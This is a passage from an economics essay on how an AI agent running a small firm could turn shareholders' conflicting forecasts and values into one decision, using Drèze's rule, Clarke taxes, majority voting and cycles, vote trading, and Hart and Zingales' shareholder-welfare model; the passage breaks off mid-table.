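0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 20 = 92,

and the agent chooses Steady. The reports now reveal only which plan each owner prefers. The rule has turned into a vote weighted by shares, in which Expand needs more than 4/9 of them.

Kihlstrom and Laffont (1982), in *A Competitive Entrepreneurial Model of a Stock Market*, describe a firm's production decision as a public good for its shareholders, because they all get the same plan. Drèze and colleagues say that false reports are therefore the same problem here as for any public good. They note that an owner has one reason not to inflate her valuation of all future profits: doing so would push the firm to invest more today than she wants. Chloe doesn't have this reason, because Steady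 and Expand cost the same. Drèze and colleagues assume that owners don't behave strategically and leave the problem to later research.

The Clarke tax, named after the economist Edward Clarke, is a standard remedy for false reports in decisions about public goods. An owner whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to the other owners' net loss from the change, according to their own reports. If Chloe's false report tips the choice to Steady, she pays 15.6, which is Ana's gain from Expand minus Ben's loss. She would pay 15.6 to avoid a loss of 6.5, so she does better to report honestly. The same reasoning applies to Ana and Ben.

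But the payments that keep reports honest can cost the owners more than the decision gains them. When everyone tells the truth, Ana's report changes the decision, since Ben and Chloe alone would choose Steady. She therefore pays 9.3. Ben and Chloe can't have this money as compensation, because they would then have a reason to exaggerate their losses. If it goes to an outsider, the owners give up 9.3 to make a choice that gains them 9.1, which leaves them worse off as a group than if they had stayed with Steady.

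Ben and Chloe can also get around the tax by working together. If both report a value of 20, the agent chooses Steady and neither pays, because either report alone would have been enough. More generally, no scheme can make honesty each owner's best policy whatever the others report, always pick the plan with the largest sum, and also keep all the money among the owners.

These owners disagree about demand, which they will eventually observe, so the agent could instead fine them for bad forecasts. If the fine is proportional to the square of the forecast's error, an owner with no stake in the decision does best to report the probability she believes. But Chloe wants Steady, and to get it she has to report a probability of high demand below about 0.098 instead of 0.3. The fine has to be at least 159 times the squared error to make this not worthwhile for her. At that rate, if she reported honestly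 and demand turned out high, she would owe 78, while her shares would bring her only 50 under Expand. The agent can divide each owner's fine between the other two, so the owners lose nothing as a group, but each has to accept a large bet. The agent also can't use fines to test Chloe's claim that she would pay 9 to spare the neighbours, because no later event can prove it false.

### The currency of compensation

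The weighted sum also depends on the unit in which owners state their valuations. *Investment decisions and normalization with incomplete markets* (Ventura, 1998) describes a firm with two owners that puts in k units of goods in one period and k/2 in the next, and produces 2√k in the third. The owners value goods in the three periods differently, and no market lets them trade one period's goods for another's. If they have equal shares, the rule sets k at 1.31 when valuations are stated in first-period goods, 1.96 in second-period goods, and 0.64 in third-period goods. One owner does best with third-period units and the other with second-period units.

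The same thing can reverse the choice in the example firm. Suppose that Ana will pay compensation only if demand is high. She expects each unit she promises to cost her 0.7, so her gain of 18.4 lets her promise up to 26.3. Ben thinks he has a 0.4 chance of being paid and wants a promise of 7, while Chloe thinks she has a 0.3 chance and wants 21.7. The total of 28.7 is more than Ana can promise, so the agent chooses Steady. If compensation is in ordinary money, payable whatever happens, the agent chooses Expand.

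If owners could trade freely between the units, they would agree on an exchange rate and the choice of unit wouldn't matter. Without such a market, the agent can specify the currency in which the owners will actually pay each other, but that choice may determine which plan wins.

### An outcome that every other plan can improve on

Even with honest reports and a settled unit, Drèze's rule can lead to a poor outcome. Dierker, Dierker and Grodal (2001), in *Nonexistence of Constrained Efficient Equilibria when Markets are Incomplete*, construct an economy with one firm and three consumers, who can save only by investing in it. One of two events will occur, and the firm chooses what fraction of its output, from 2/3 to 0.99, to assign to the first. One consumer wants output only in the first event, and the other two want it only in the second. The only fraction consistent with Drèze's rule is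 about 0.7. Yet with suitable side payments, every other fraction would make everyone better off.

This happens because the first consumer invests more when she has less money. To move the fraction from 0.7 to 0.99, she must pay the other two about 0.07 each. This makes her poorer, so she roughly doubles her investment in the firm, from 0.35 to 0.69. The firm now produces almost exactly what she wants, and she ends up better off. Drèze's test doesn't detect this because it keeps everyone's shares fixed when comparing plans.

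The example depends on the first consumer's unusual response to losing money. If each owner values an extra unit of today's money the same however much she has, as Ana, Ben and Chloe do, maximizing the owners' total surplus gives an efficient outcome. In Dierker and colleagues' economy, taking 0.2 units from the first consumer at the start and dividing them between the others also solves the problem. The rule then leads to 0.99, and all three consumers are better off than before.

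### What an agent could learn by asking

Drèze and colleagues concede that in large listed companies, shareholders' valuations have "no natural channel of expression". In later work, Drèze gave each member of a board of directors a veto and applied the test to the board. An AI agent that can question every owner would not need this substitute. It could ask Ana what income in each event is worth to her, which shares she plans to sell and how she expects the price to react. It could also calculate and collect the side payments. Crès and Tvede (2004), in *The Dreze and Grossman-Hart criteria for production in incomplete markets*, consider these payments likely to be efficient but difficult to implement, and compare them with majority voting. The agent could also propose a plan, a set of payments and a new division of shares as a single package, which would deal with Dierker and colleagues' example.

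Drèze's rule is harder to apply when a firm's shares keep changing hands, because its natural extension requires the valuations of everyone who will hold them at each later date. Drèze and colleagues call this requirement prohibitive, and an agent can't interview people who haven't bought their shares yet.

Asking Chloe more questions won't necessarily make her honest, either. The agent could check her answers against each other and against her other investments, but she could use her own AI model to help keep a false story consistent. And where there is no market for claims on demand, she has no past trades in them for the agent to check.

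The agent could avoid asking for valuations by making a fixed offer. For example, it could propose that the firm choose Expand and that Ana pay Ben 4 and Chloe 8. If anyone refused, the firm would choose Steady. All three would accept, nobody would gain by lying, and all the money would stay among the owners. But the agent has to guess the amounts. If it offered Chloe only 6, she would refuse, and the owners would miss a gain of 9.1. It also can't improve the offer after a refusal, because owners who expected a better one would have a reason to turn down the first.

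## Letting the owners vote on each plan

The agent can also put the plans to a vote, so nobody has to state or guess an amount of money. Ana, Ben and Chloe each cast as many votes as they have shares, and the agent carries out the plan that gets more than half. Ana's 40% goes to Expand and the other 60% to Steady, so the agent chooses Steady. With only two plans, no owner can gain by voting for the one they like less, so voting also removes the incentive for false reports.

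Expand won under the share-weighted sum because Ana expected to gain about twice as much as Ben and Chloe together expected to lose. A vote does not take the size of these gains and losses into account. Ben's 35% counts in full against Expand, although he expects to lose only 2.8. If he raised his chance of high demand from 0.4 to 0.45, he would switch sides and Expand would win with 75% of the vote. Ana could raise hers from 0.7 to 1 without changing the result.

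### A cycle with three plans

When the owners disagree only about the chance of high demand, majority voting ranks any number of plans consistently. Chloe is the least optimistic about demand, Ana is the most optimistic, and Ben is in between. If Ben prefers the riskier of two plans, so does Ana, and if he prefers the safer one, so does Chloe. Ben is therefore always in the majority, and the firm's choices match his preferences.

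This changes when the owners disagree about more than one number. Suppose demand can be high, middling or low, and Expand pays 20 unless demand is high. A third plan, Discount, launches a cheaper product that sells best when customers have a little less to spend. Discount pays 120 if demand is high, 150 if it is middling and nothing if it is low.

| Owner | Share | Chances of high, middling and low demand | Steady | Expand | Discount |
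|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 100 | 146 | 114 |
| Ben | 35% | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 100 | 92 | 123 |
| Chloe | 25% | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 100 | 74 | 51 |

Steady still beats Expand with 60% of the votes. Discount beats Steady with 75%, from Ana and Ben. But Expand beats Discount with 65%, from Ana and Chloe. These results form a Condorcet cycle, so whichever plan the firm adopts, a majority wants to replace it with another.

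If the agent holds two votes in a row, their order determines the winner. When Discount faces Steady first and the winner faces Expand, the firm chooses Expand. When Steady faces Expand first, it chooses Discount. Owners who think ahead can change these results. Ben, for example, may vote against Discount in the first round if he sees that it would lose to Expand in the second. Even then, each of the three plans wins under one of the three possible orders. An agent that sets the order can therefore choose the plan while obeying the result of every vote.

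### Why only the largest owner's favourite can be stable

DeMarzo (1993) proved in *Majority Voting and Corporate Control* that when markets are incomplete, any plan that no majority wants to replace is generically the best plan for the firm's largest shareholder, meaning that any exceptions depend on coincidences that a small change in the owners' circumstances would remove.

Suppose the firm's current plan is Ben's favourite, and the firm can adjust it by small amounts, shifting some of its payoff between high, middling and low demand. Some small changes would leave Ana exactly as well off as before, and Chloe will usually like either such a change or its reverse. If the firm alters whichever one she likes very slightly in Ana's favour, Ana and Chloe will both support it, and together they have 65% of the votes.

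The same argument works with any number of owners. Let the plan be the favourite of an owner with share i, and let another owner have a larger share j. Start with a change to which the larger owner is indifferent. Every other owner, apart from the one whose favourite is already in place, supports either the change or its reverse. After a slight alteration, the larger owner supports both. The shares of the two groups of supporters then add up to

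(1 − i − j) + 2j = 1 + j − i,

which is more than 1, so at least one group has more than half. With Ana and Ben the total is 1.05, made up of Ana and Chloe's 65% and Ana's 40% alone. A plan that is nobody's favourite fails too, because the total is then 1 + j.

The argument requires at least two independent ways of changing the plan, and owners whose wishes don't line up. So it didn't apply when the owners disagreed about a single number and Ben, who has fewer shares than Ana, always won.

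The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a stable plan exists. Ben and Chloe can defeat Ana's favourite with any change they both like, and they can find one unless they want exactly opposite things. For the example firm, DeMarzo's result mostly means that no plan is stable. If Ana had more than half of the shares, her favourite would be stable, but that is obvious without the theorem because she could outvote the others.

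*Shareholder Voting Power* (2026) recounts that Elon Musk was deemed a controlling shareholder of Tesla, and so subject to special duties, with only 22% of its voting stock. Delaware lawmakers then decided that holding less than a third of the votes cannot by itself make someone a controlling shareholder. Ana and Ben are both above that threshold. DeMarzo's result, unlike this law, depends on who has the most shares, and that owner may have far less than a third.

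DeMarzo also considered a board of directors that controls which proposals shareholders vote on. He found that shareholders outside the board then have no influence on the firm's plan. In an AI-run firm, whoever tells the agent how to draw up the ballot could have the same power as the board.

### Requiring a larger majority

Owners can make plans more stable by requiring more than a simple majority to replace one. If the example firm requires two thirds, Steady still loses to Discount, but neither Expand nor Discount can be replaced, because only 60% of votes favor replacing Expand and only 65% favor replacing Discount. The firm keeps whichever of the two it adopts first. Expand is the hardest plan to remove and also has the largest share-weighted value, although with only three owners this may be a coincidence.

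Crès and Tvede, in *Production in Incomplete Markets*, give a general formula for the majority that ensures a stable plan exists. If k markets are missing, the required majority is k/(k + 1). This is half with one missing market, two thirds with two, and 91% with ten. A firm facing many risks that nobody can trade would therefore need near-unanimity, which makes it very hard to change anything.

They also find conditions under which a majority below 64% is enough, however many markets are missing. The stable plan is then the one that Drèze's rule selects. This is attractive because the firm could get the plan that side payments support without anyone making the payments. But the result assumes a very large number of investors whose circumstances vary smoothly, without separate camps. It also assumes that the investors all use the same probabilities and differ only in their other income and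 their tastes, so we can infer little from it about owners who disagree about facts.

### Deciding to start and deciding to stop

Owners who vote on one of an agent's plans for their firm know that they will also vote on the next. *Belief Polarization and Investment* (Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak, 2019) shows that this can make a group reject a project that every member would accept if deciding alone.

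In their model, the members of a group vote on whether to buy an asset that produces a fluctuating cash flow. Later, any member can call a vote on abandoning it in return for a fixed sum. Both decisions need more than half the votes. The members share all costs and proceeds equally, have the same information and don't mind risk. They agree on how much the cash flow fluctuates, but not on how fast it will grow on average.

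Suppose there are N members, the cash flow is now x, and the group will quit when it falls to q. To a member who expects growth of μ, a share in the asset is worth

(1/N) × [x/(r − μ) + (D − q/(r − μ)) × (x/q)^(−m)],

where r is the interest rate, D is the sum the group gets for quitting, and m is a positive number that depends on r, μ and the size of the fluctuations. The first term is the value of keeping the asset forever. The second is what quitting adds. When the cash flow reaches q, the group exchanges a stream worth q/(r − μ) for D, and the last factor discounts this gain for the time it may take to get there.

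Garlappi and colleagues illustrate the model with four members who expect growth of between 1% and 4.9% a year. The interest rate is 5%, the volatility of the cash flow is 30%, and quitting pays each member 1. If the cash flow starts at 0.10 a year for the whole group, the formula gives these values:

| Member | Expected growth | Cash flow at which the member would quit | Value if the member decides when to quit | Value if the group decides |
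|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.068 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.061 | 1.10 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 4% | 0.020 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 4 | 4.9% | 0.002 | 25.0 | 24.3 |

Quitting takes three votes. Members 1 and 2 are ready early, but member 3 will not agree until the cash flow has dropped to 0.020, so member 3 decides when the group quits.

Buying the asset also takes three votes. Members 3 and 4 favor buying, so the result depends on member 2. At a cost of 1.05 each, all four would buy the asset if each could choose when to quit. But under member 3's timing it is worth only 0.96 to member 2 and 0.89 to member 1, so both vote against it and the group turns it down on a two-two tie. At a cost of 1.08 each, three of the four would buy it alone, but the group still turns it down.

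For member 1, keeping the asset forever is worth 0.63. Quitting at 0.068 adds 0.43, while quitting at 0.020 adds only 0.27. The vote fails because of this difference, so it would pass if members 2 and 3 had similar forecasts and wanted to quit at similar times. The result also depends on the decisions going in opposite directions, first into a risk and then out of it. If the group were voting on whether to buy the asset and later on whether to buy more, the more pessimistic of the two middle members would decide both votes.

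Stricter voting rules make things worse. If every decision has to be unanimous, member 4 decides when to quit. The asset is then worth only 0.68 to member 1, who can now block the purchase alone.

In the 2019 version, a group with an odd number of members avoids the problem under simple majority voting, because the middle member decides both votes. But in the version that Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak (2022) published as *Group-Managed Real Options*, the group also chooses when to invest, and no middle member's preferences can reproduce the group's behaviour. Groups of any size may then invest too late, or reject projects that most of their members would accept if they were deciding alone.

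If the owners of the example firm disagree only about one number, then under simple majority Ben decides both whether to start a project and when to stop it. Under a two-thirds rule, Ana and Ben would have enough votes to start a project, but Ben and Chloe wouldn't have enough to stop it. Ben would then decide whether to start and Ana would decide when to stop, so Ben might refuse projects he likes.

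The four members could solve their problem by letting member 1 decide when to quit. The asset would then be worth at least 1.06 to each of them, and all four would vote to buy it at 1.05. An agent could offer them a single proposal to buy now and quit when the cash flow falls to 0.068. But at that point the other three members will want to carry on, and they have enough votes to change the agent's instructions. Member 1 should agree to the purchase only if the agent will refuse to hold a vote on changing them.

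### Averaging forecasts at every step

The agent could avoid repeated votes by averaging the owners' forecasts, keeping each owner's weight fixed over time. For owners who don't mind risk, this is equivalent to the share-weighted rule. *Ambiguity and the corporation* (Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak, 2017) shows that such an agent may make a plan and then abandon it, even though the plan allowed for everything that has happened since.

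Suppose the example firm chooses Expand, sees its first orders, and can then close the project and receive 80 for certain. Ana puts the chance of weak orders at 0.2, while Ben and Chloe put it at 0.5. If orders are weak, Ana will put the chance of high demand at 0.6, and Ben and Chloe will put it at 0.2. Continuing will then be worth 128 to Ana and 56 to each of the others.

Before the orders arrive, the agent works out what it would gain by continuing after weak orders instead of closing. It weights each owner's view by shareholding and by how likely that owner thinks weak orders are:

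0.4 × 0.2 × (128 − 80) + 0.6 × 0.5 × (56 − 80) = −3.36.

It therefore plans to close if orders are weak. Once they have turned out weak, the probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5 no longer matter, and the calculation becomes

0.4 × (128 − 80) + 0.6 × (56 − 80) = 4.8.

The agent now continues. Ana's opinion about what to do after weak orders counted for little at first, because she thought weak orders were unlikely. Once they arrive, it counts for a full 40%. If her weight moved with the evidence, it would fall to 21% at this point, and the agent would keep to its plan.

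This inconsistency can also prevent investment. In the model, the group may decline a project even though every member thinks investing is best, because members foresee how the group will settle a later dispute. Garlappi and colleagues find that trade usually helps. The member with the highest valuation can buy out the others and invest. The group can also sell outsiders a security that changes what the members receive in each event, so that they no longer disagree about what to do later. In some cases, trade leads to too much investment.

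Thakor and Whited linked disagreement between shareholders and managers to lower investment, and found a larger effect in firms with more financial flexibility. This fits the idea that people hold back when they expect to dislike later decisions, since a manager with plenty of money has more freedom to make such decisions. But their study doesn't test the voting models.

### Buying votes before the ballot

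Shareholders, unlike citizens, can buy and sell their votes along with their shares. If Ana buys 11 percentage points of the firm from Ben for 13, she will have 51% and can choose Expand. Ben's remaining 24% is worth 22.08 to him under Expand, and with the 13 he has slightly more than the 35 he would get from Steady. Ana's 51% is worth 74.46 to her, or 61.46 after paying Ben, compared with 40 under Steady. Chloe loses 6.5 and gets no compensation, whereas the share-weighted rule with side payments would have required Ana to compensate both Ben and Chloe.

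Levit, Malenko and Maug (2026), in *The Voting Premium*, study large shareholders who buy shares from people who disagree with them but don't reach a majority. These purchases change who is left to vote, which can make shares with votes worth more than shares without them. This premium can also be negative, because small shareholders may free-ride on the large one.

Trading also affects votes when every shareholder is small. *Trading and Shareholder Democracy* (Levit, Malenko and Maug, 2024) models a firm whose many shareholders trade and then vote on a proposal. Some are biased in favour of it and others against it, and public news about its merits arrives between the trading and the vote. The model has only one equilibrium if a board decides, but it may have two if the shareholders vote, because people trade according to the result they expect, which helps bring that result about.

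Suppose that instead of Ana, Ben and Chloe, the firm has thousands of small investors who hold the same opinions in the same proportions. If everyone expects Steady to win, a share is worth the same to all of them, so nobody has a reason to trade and Steady wins with 60% of the vote. If everyone expects Expand to win, those who think like Ben and Chloe will sell to those who think like Ana, and Expand will win. The same firm can end up with either plan, depending on what people expected. Levit and colleagues think evidence on real shareholders, including the work of Li, Maug and Schwartz-Ziv, is consistent with such a loop.

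Requiring a larger majority may not help, because the opponents may have sold nearly all their shares by the time of the vote. Crès and Tvede construct an example in which two plans keep displacing each other even when a change requires almost every vote. In their earlier comparison of the share-weighted rules, they found that expectations can either help or undermine the voting when final shares count, as in Drèze's rule. The Grossman–Hart rule doesn't have this problem, since it uses the shares people held before trading.

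An agent also can't use the share price to judge whether a vote went well. In Levit and colleagues' model, the price depends on the marginal shareholder, who is only just willing to hold the shares and has the mildest views of anyone who does. The welfare of the original shareholders depends on the average holder after trading, whose views are stronger. The result of the vote depends on the median voter, who may be somewhere between the two. A change in the voting rule can therefore move the result closer to what the average holder wants but further from what the marginal holder wants. In that case, the price falls while the shareholders as a group become better off.

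Cheaper trading can similarly hurt shareholders when they vote on plans. It lets shares move to the people who value them most, which always benefits shareholders if a board makes the decisions. But when shareholders vote, cheaper trading also lets people with extreme views gather more of the votes, and the firm may then choose a plan that suits them but not the more moderate holders. This can lower the share price, which also hurts the people who sold.

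### Leaving the decision to a board

Levit and colleagues find that a board can do better than a vote only if it acts on the preferences of the people who will own the shares after trading. This can benefit even original owners who dislike the board's plan, because they can sell at a higher price to people who like it. The comparison leaves out the special knowledge a board might have and the risk that it would act in its own interest.

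An AI agent with authority to decide could replace such a board. It would have to estimate the views of future owners, but if Ana, Ben and Chloe don't intend to sell, they are the future owners, and they have the same disagreement.

The owners may also refuse to hand over the decision. In *Trading and Shareholder Voting*, an earlier version of the work, Levit, Malenko and Maug (2019) point out that shareholders who intend to buy more shares may prefer decisions that keep the price down, and so may reject the best board to increase their trading profits. If Ana were planning to buy more shares next month, she might vote against an agent that would raise the share price this month.

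## Letting the owners vote on values

Chloe's vote against Expand may reflect her view of demand, her concern for the neighbours, or both. The owners could separate these questions by leaving the facts to market prices and voting only on how much profit to give up to avoid harm. Hart and Zingales (2017) argue for votes of this kind in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. They think a company should pursue what its shareholders want overall, including for other people, and that a vote is a practical way to find out what that is.

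### Friedman's case for profit

In a 1970 article, the economist Milton Friedman argued that executives work for a company's owners and should run it as the owners wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethics. Owners who care about other things can spend their own money on them, and governments can deal with externalities.

Hart and Zingales agree that executives should do what the owners wish, but doubt that the owners wish only for money. Shareholders also buy electric cars and free-range chicken. Someone who would spend $100 to prevent $120 worth of pollution damage would presumably want her company to do the same.

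Friedman has a good answer when people outside the firm can prevent the harm as cheaply as the firm can. Suppose state claims cost 0.5 each, so Expand is worth 10 more than Steady. Suppose also that the harm to the neighbours is noise, and that soundproofing their homes costs 5, whoever pays for it. Ben's share of the extra 10 is 3.5 and Chloe's is 2.5. If Ben puts 3 towards the soundproofing and Chloe puts in 2, the neighbours hear nothing, Ben and Chloe are each still 0.5 better off than under Steady, and Ana is 4 better off. The firm should therefore expand and let the owners who care about the neighbours pay for the soundproofing.

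If soundproofing costs 20, this no longer works. The owners together would pay only 12 to prevent the noise, so nobody buys the soundproofing. But the firm can prevent the noise for 10 by choosing Steady.

Hart and Zingales think many real harms are like this. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the sort used in mass killings. Shareholders who worry about shootings could spend their dividends on gun control, but it may be more efficient for Walmart not to sell the magazines. Similarly, an oil company's shareholders can't usually buy a project that undoes the drilling. But Hart and Zingales agree with Friedman about charity, because a company has no advantage over its shareholders in giving money away.

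They also concede that profit would be the right goal if laws made companies pay for all the harm they do. They doubt that politics works this well, and some aims, such as treating workers with dignity, are hard to write into a regulation. How far this weakens Friedman's case depends on the country and the harm.

### A clean plan and a dirty plan

In Hart and Zingales' model, a company chooses between a clean plan with profit C and a dirty plan with a higher profit D, which does harm worth h to outsiders. An owner with a share s of the company puts a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on the gain to society and the rest on her own gain. To her, the dirty plan is worth

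(1 − λ)sD + λs(D − h) = s(D − λh),

and the clean plan is worth sC. She votes for the clean plan if

λ > (D − C)/h.

If the clean plan earns $100 and the dirty plan earns $150 but does $60 of harm, the clean plan gives up $50 of profit to prevent $60 of harm. An owner votes for it if her λ, the weight she puts on a dollar of harm relative to a dollar of profit, is above 5/6. The company chooses the clean plan if the median owner's λ is above this threshold. When preventing harm reduces profit by the same amount, as with a donation to charity, the threshold is 1, and nobody votes for the clean plan because no owner's λ is above 1.

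The share s drops out of the condition because Hart and Zingales assume owners feel responsible for harm only in proportion to their stake. They also assume owners feel responsible only for decisions they take part in. Such owners may vote against selling tobacco to children but will still pay full price for tobacco shares, because only the money affects their welfare once the vote is over.

This describes many investors fairly well, but it makes "shareholder welfare" an odd name for the goal. After the vote, the dirty plan leaves every shareholder better off because it pays more. The name makes sense only if welfare means what the owners prefer when they decide.

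### Takeovers and competition

Owners who would vote for the clean plan may still sell to someone who will choose the dirty one. Suppose the company above is clean and worth 100. A raider who cares only about money offers 120 for all of it, and announces that if he gets more than half of the shares, he will force out the remaining owners at a price based on 110. Owners who sell are paid at the 120 price whether or not the raid succeeds. Owners who refuse get the lower price if it succeeds, and keep shares in a company worth 100 if it fails. No owner has enough shares to decide the outcome, so nobody feels responsible for it and everyone sells. The raider switches to the dirty plan and makes 30. Ordinary raids fail because owners wait for a higher price, and the threat to pay holdouts less removes their incentive to wait.

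No raider has a matching reason to clean up a dirty company, since he would have to pay 150 for it and it would be worth only 100 once clean. Hart and Zingales call this one-way pressure "amoral drift". A vote doesn't have this bias, because owners vote as if their own vote will decide the matter. American courts and takeover defences have since made such raids very difficult. Hart and Zingales think some drift remains because directors and fund managers mistakenly believe the law requires them to maximize shareholder value.

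Competition can make owners more willing to prevent harm, because it can reduce the profit they give up by doing so. Suppose a firm can make 10 units at a cost of 5 each with a dirty technology or 7 each with a clean one, and the dirty technology causes a total harm of 40. At a price of 10, going clean reduces profit by 20, so owners support it if their λ is above 0.5. If rivals drive the price down to 6, the clean technology would lose money, and closing the firm is a better way to avoid the harm. Closing gives up only the 10 in profit that the dirty technology would have earned, so owners support it if their λ is above 0.25.

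However, if a firm closes, a dirty rival may take over its sales. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway, and leave the question open. Owners of an AI-run firm would have to answer it when they wrote its goal. An agent that counts only the firm's own harm would close the firm, while one that counts the change in total harm might keep it running.

### One charge for the harm

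With claims still at 0.5, only the noise divides the owners.

| Owner | Share of the extra 10 | Would pay to prevent the harm | Net gain from Expand | Charge the owner wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| Ben | 3.5 | 3 | +0.5 | 8.6 |
| Chloe | 2.5 | 9 | −6.5 | 36 |
| Total | 10 | 12 | −2 | |

Expand wins with 75% of the votes, although it leaves the owners as a group 2 worse off than Steady would. Chloe could pay Ana 4 and Ben 0.5 to accept Steady and still be 2 better off than under Expand. But she only needs Ben's vote, which she could buy for slightly more than 0.5.

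The owners could agree on a single charge for the harm instead of voting on Expand. The agent would subtract this charge from the value of any plan that causes the harm. The last column shows the charge each owner wants, which is the amount the owner would pay to prevent the harm divided by the owner's share, because an owner bears only that share of any lost profit. Chloe would pay 9 of her own money and has a share of 0.25, so she wants a charge of 9/0.25 = 36.

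If the owners vote on the size of the charge, the share-weighted median wins, which is 8.6. Ben and Chloe can defeat anything lower, and Ana and Ben can defeat anything higher. Expand is then worth 110 − 8.6 = 101.4, and the agent chooses it. The share-weighted mean is

0.4 × 0 + 0.35 × 8.6 + 0.25 × 36 = 12,

which equals the total that the owners would pay to prevent the harm. With this charge, Expand is worth 98 and the agent chooses Steady.

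So the mean favours the plan with the larger total gain, provided the owners are honest. But Ben slightly prefers Expand, and if he claims not to mind the noise at all, the mean falls to 9 and he gets it. Chloe could then ask for 50, which would bring the mean back up to 12.5. Under the median, Chloe gains nothing by exaggerating, since asking for 360 has the same effect as asking for 36. Ben has no reason to lie either, because the charge is already what he wants.

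A charge also applies to plans that nobody had thought of, unlike a vote on two named plans. Suppose the agent finds that spending 9 on quieter machines would eliminate the noise from Expand and leave the plan worth 101. If the charge is 8.6, the agent keeps the noisy version, which is worth 101.4 after the charge. If the charge is 12, it buys the machines, and all three owners are better off than under Steady.

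### Selling, boycotting and voting

Owners who dislike what a company does can also sell their shares, and customers can stop buying its products. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, compare these forms of exit with voting. In their model, a dirty firm does harm h and can prevent it by spending c. An owner with a share s considers her own loss, the harm prevented and the cost to the other owners, and gives the last two a weight of λ. She votes to clean up if

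−sc + λ[h − (1 − s)c] > 0.

If she owns only a tiny part of the firm, s is close to zero and the condition becomes λ(h − c) > 0. An owner who cares about others even slightly will then vote to clean up whenever this prevents more harm than it costs. If most owners are like this, a majority vote gives the best result for society. Like a tax, the vote makes everyone contribute once the majority has decided.

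Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 released a toxic substance into the Ohio River rather than spend $19 million on incinerating it. The release did $350 million of damage. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont, so incineration would have cost them $3.8 million, and they would have wanted it only if their λ was above about 0.01. An investor with a diversified portfolio of $500,000 in today's market would lose about 19 cents from incineration, and would vote for it if she would give up that much for a social gain of $331 million. The calculation is hypothetical, and Broccardo and colleagues have no evidence that the Bronfmans took part in the decision.

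Exit has a weaker effect because other people buy what the objectors give up. If a fraction μ of investors refuse to hold dirty shares, the price of a firm falls by only μc, and the number of firms that clean up is

μN − μ(1 − μ)c/(γσ²).

N is the number of firms, γ measures how much investors dislike risk, and σ² is the variance of profits. For example, if c/(γσ²) is half of N and a fifth of investors divest, only 12% of firms clean up. If investors hardly mind risk, those who don't divest will buy the unwanted shares for almost the same price, so a small group of divestors will change nothing.

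Divesting is also expensive for the people who do it. A voter shares the cost of cleaning up with all the other owners, while a divestor accepts a lower return on her whole portfolio. Broccardo and colleagues prove that nobody divests unless somebody's λh is at least three quarters of c. With DuPont's figures, this requires someone with a λ of at least 0.04, who would give up 19 cents for a social gain of $4.70. Boycotts follow the same formula, with the slope of consumers' demand in place of γσ². Both kinds of exit also depend on people keeping their word. Once a firm has cleaned up, divestors can gain by quietly switching to dirty shares, which cost the same and pay more.

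Most of the evidence on divestment that Broccardo and colleagues cite agrees with the model. For example, divestment from South Africa under apartheid had no effect on the share prices of South African companies. Boycotts have a more mixed record. In one study they cite, 24 of 90 boycotts at least partly succeeded, though perhaps through bad publicity rather than lost sales.

### Where voting fails

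If most owners don't care about others at all, they will vote against cleaning up. Exit is then the better strategy, though it falls short of the best outcome. Exit can even do damage, because some firms may clean up when doing so costs more than the harm it prevents.

Owners will also vote to clean up too much if they count the harm but ignore the cost to other owners. They may vote to clean up too little if each dollar matters more to them as they get poorer and they vote on all their companies at once. Getting a proposal onto the ballot also costs money, which no small investor has a reason to spend. A fund could submit proposals and charge its investors for it. If a proposal cost $1 million in DuPont's case, the fund would attract people with a λ above 0.003, provided most shareholders would support the proposal.

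Broccardo and colleagues take people's attitudes as given, so they leave out one advantage of exit, which is that a boycott may change what people care about. A boycott gets into the news each time someone famous joins it, whereas a shareholder vote gets little coverage.

The result also depends on small shareholdings. Suppose the noise does 30 of harm to the neighbours. What Ben and Chloe would pay to prevent it corresponds to a λ of 0.1 for Ben and 0.3 for Chloe. Choosing Steady costs the firm 10, so for Ben the left side of the condition is

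−3.5 + 0.1 × (30 − 6.5) = −1.15,

and for Chloe it is 4.25. Ana and Ben vote for Expand and it wins, although the harm is three times the gain. If thousands of small investors held the shares instead, with the same attitudes in the same proportions, those who think like Ben would vote with those who think like Chloe, and Steady would win with 60%. Most firms that an AI agent might run in the near future, such as the café in Stockholm, are small and have few owners, so they are the kind of firm for which this argument is weakest.

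The argument assumes that an owner's concern for others doesn't shrink with their stake. Hart and Zingales assumed in 2017 that it does. Under their rule, an owner votes for Steady only if their λ is above 10/30, so neither Ben nor Chloe would support it, and dividing the shares among more people would make no difference. Broccardo and colleagues call the earlier assumption ad hoc and drop it. But whether slightly caring shareholders are enough to make voting work depends on which assumption is right, and neither model provides evidence of which is closer to how people vote.

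### What people want firms to weigh

Ericson, in *What Do Shareholders Want?*, measured how much profit people would have a firm give up for its customers. The quantity of interest is consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its buyers beyond what they pay. In Ericson's model, an owner wants the firm to value $1 of consumer surplus as much as

(γ + θ)/(α + θ)

dollars of profit, where γ is the owner's share of the consumer surplus, α is the owner's share of the firm and θ is the weight the owner puts on other people. Selfish owners still give customers some weight because they are customers too. The top tenth of Americans by income own about 71% of shares and do about 22% of the consuming, which gives a selfish weight of 0.22/0.71 = 0.31. For an ordinary investor, γ and α are both tiny, so even a little altruism pushes the weight close to 1.

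Friedman's suggestion that owners spend their dividends on good causes works poorly here. A firm that has set its price to maximize profit can lower it slightly at almost no cost, because the extra sales nearly make up for the lower price. Ericson calculates that if a typical grocery chain gave consumers a weight of 0.1, it would cut prices by 10% and lose about 1% of its profit before fixed costs. Its customers would gain about 20 times what it lost.

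In autumn 2023, Ericson surveyed a roughly representative sample of Americans from the RAND American Life Panel. Ericson had 436 respondents after excluding people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly or too slowly. They imagined voting as shareholders on whether a firm should maximize profits or set lower prices, which would cost it $1 million and benefit consumers by a stated amount. That amount started at $64 million and changed after each answer, closing in over eight questions on the amount at which the respondent had no preference. A second set of questions replaced lower prices with cleaner production.

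| Respondents | Median weight on consumers | Median weight on the environment |
|---|---|---|
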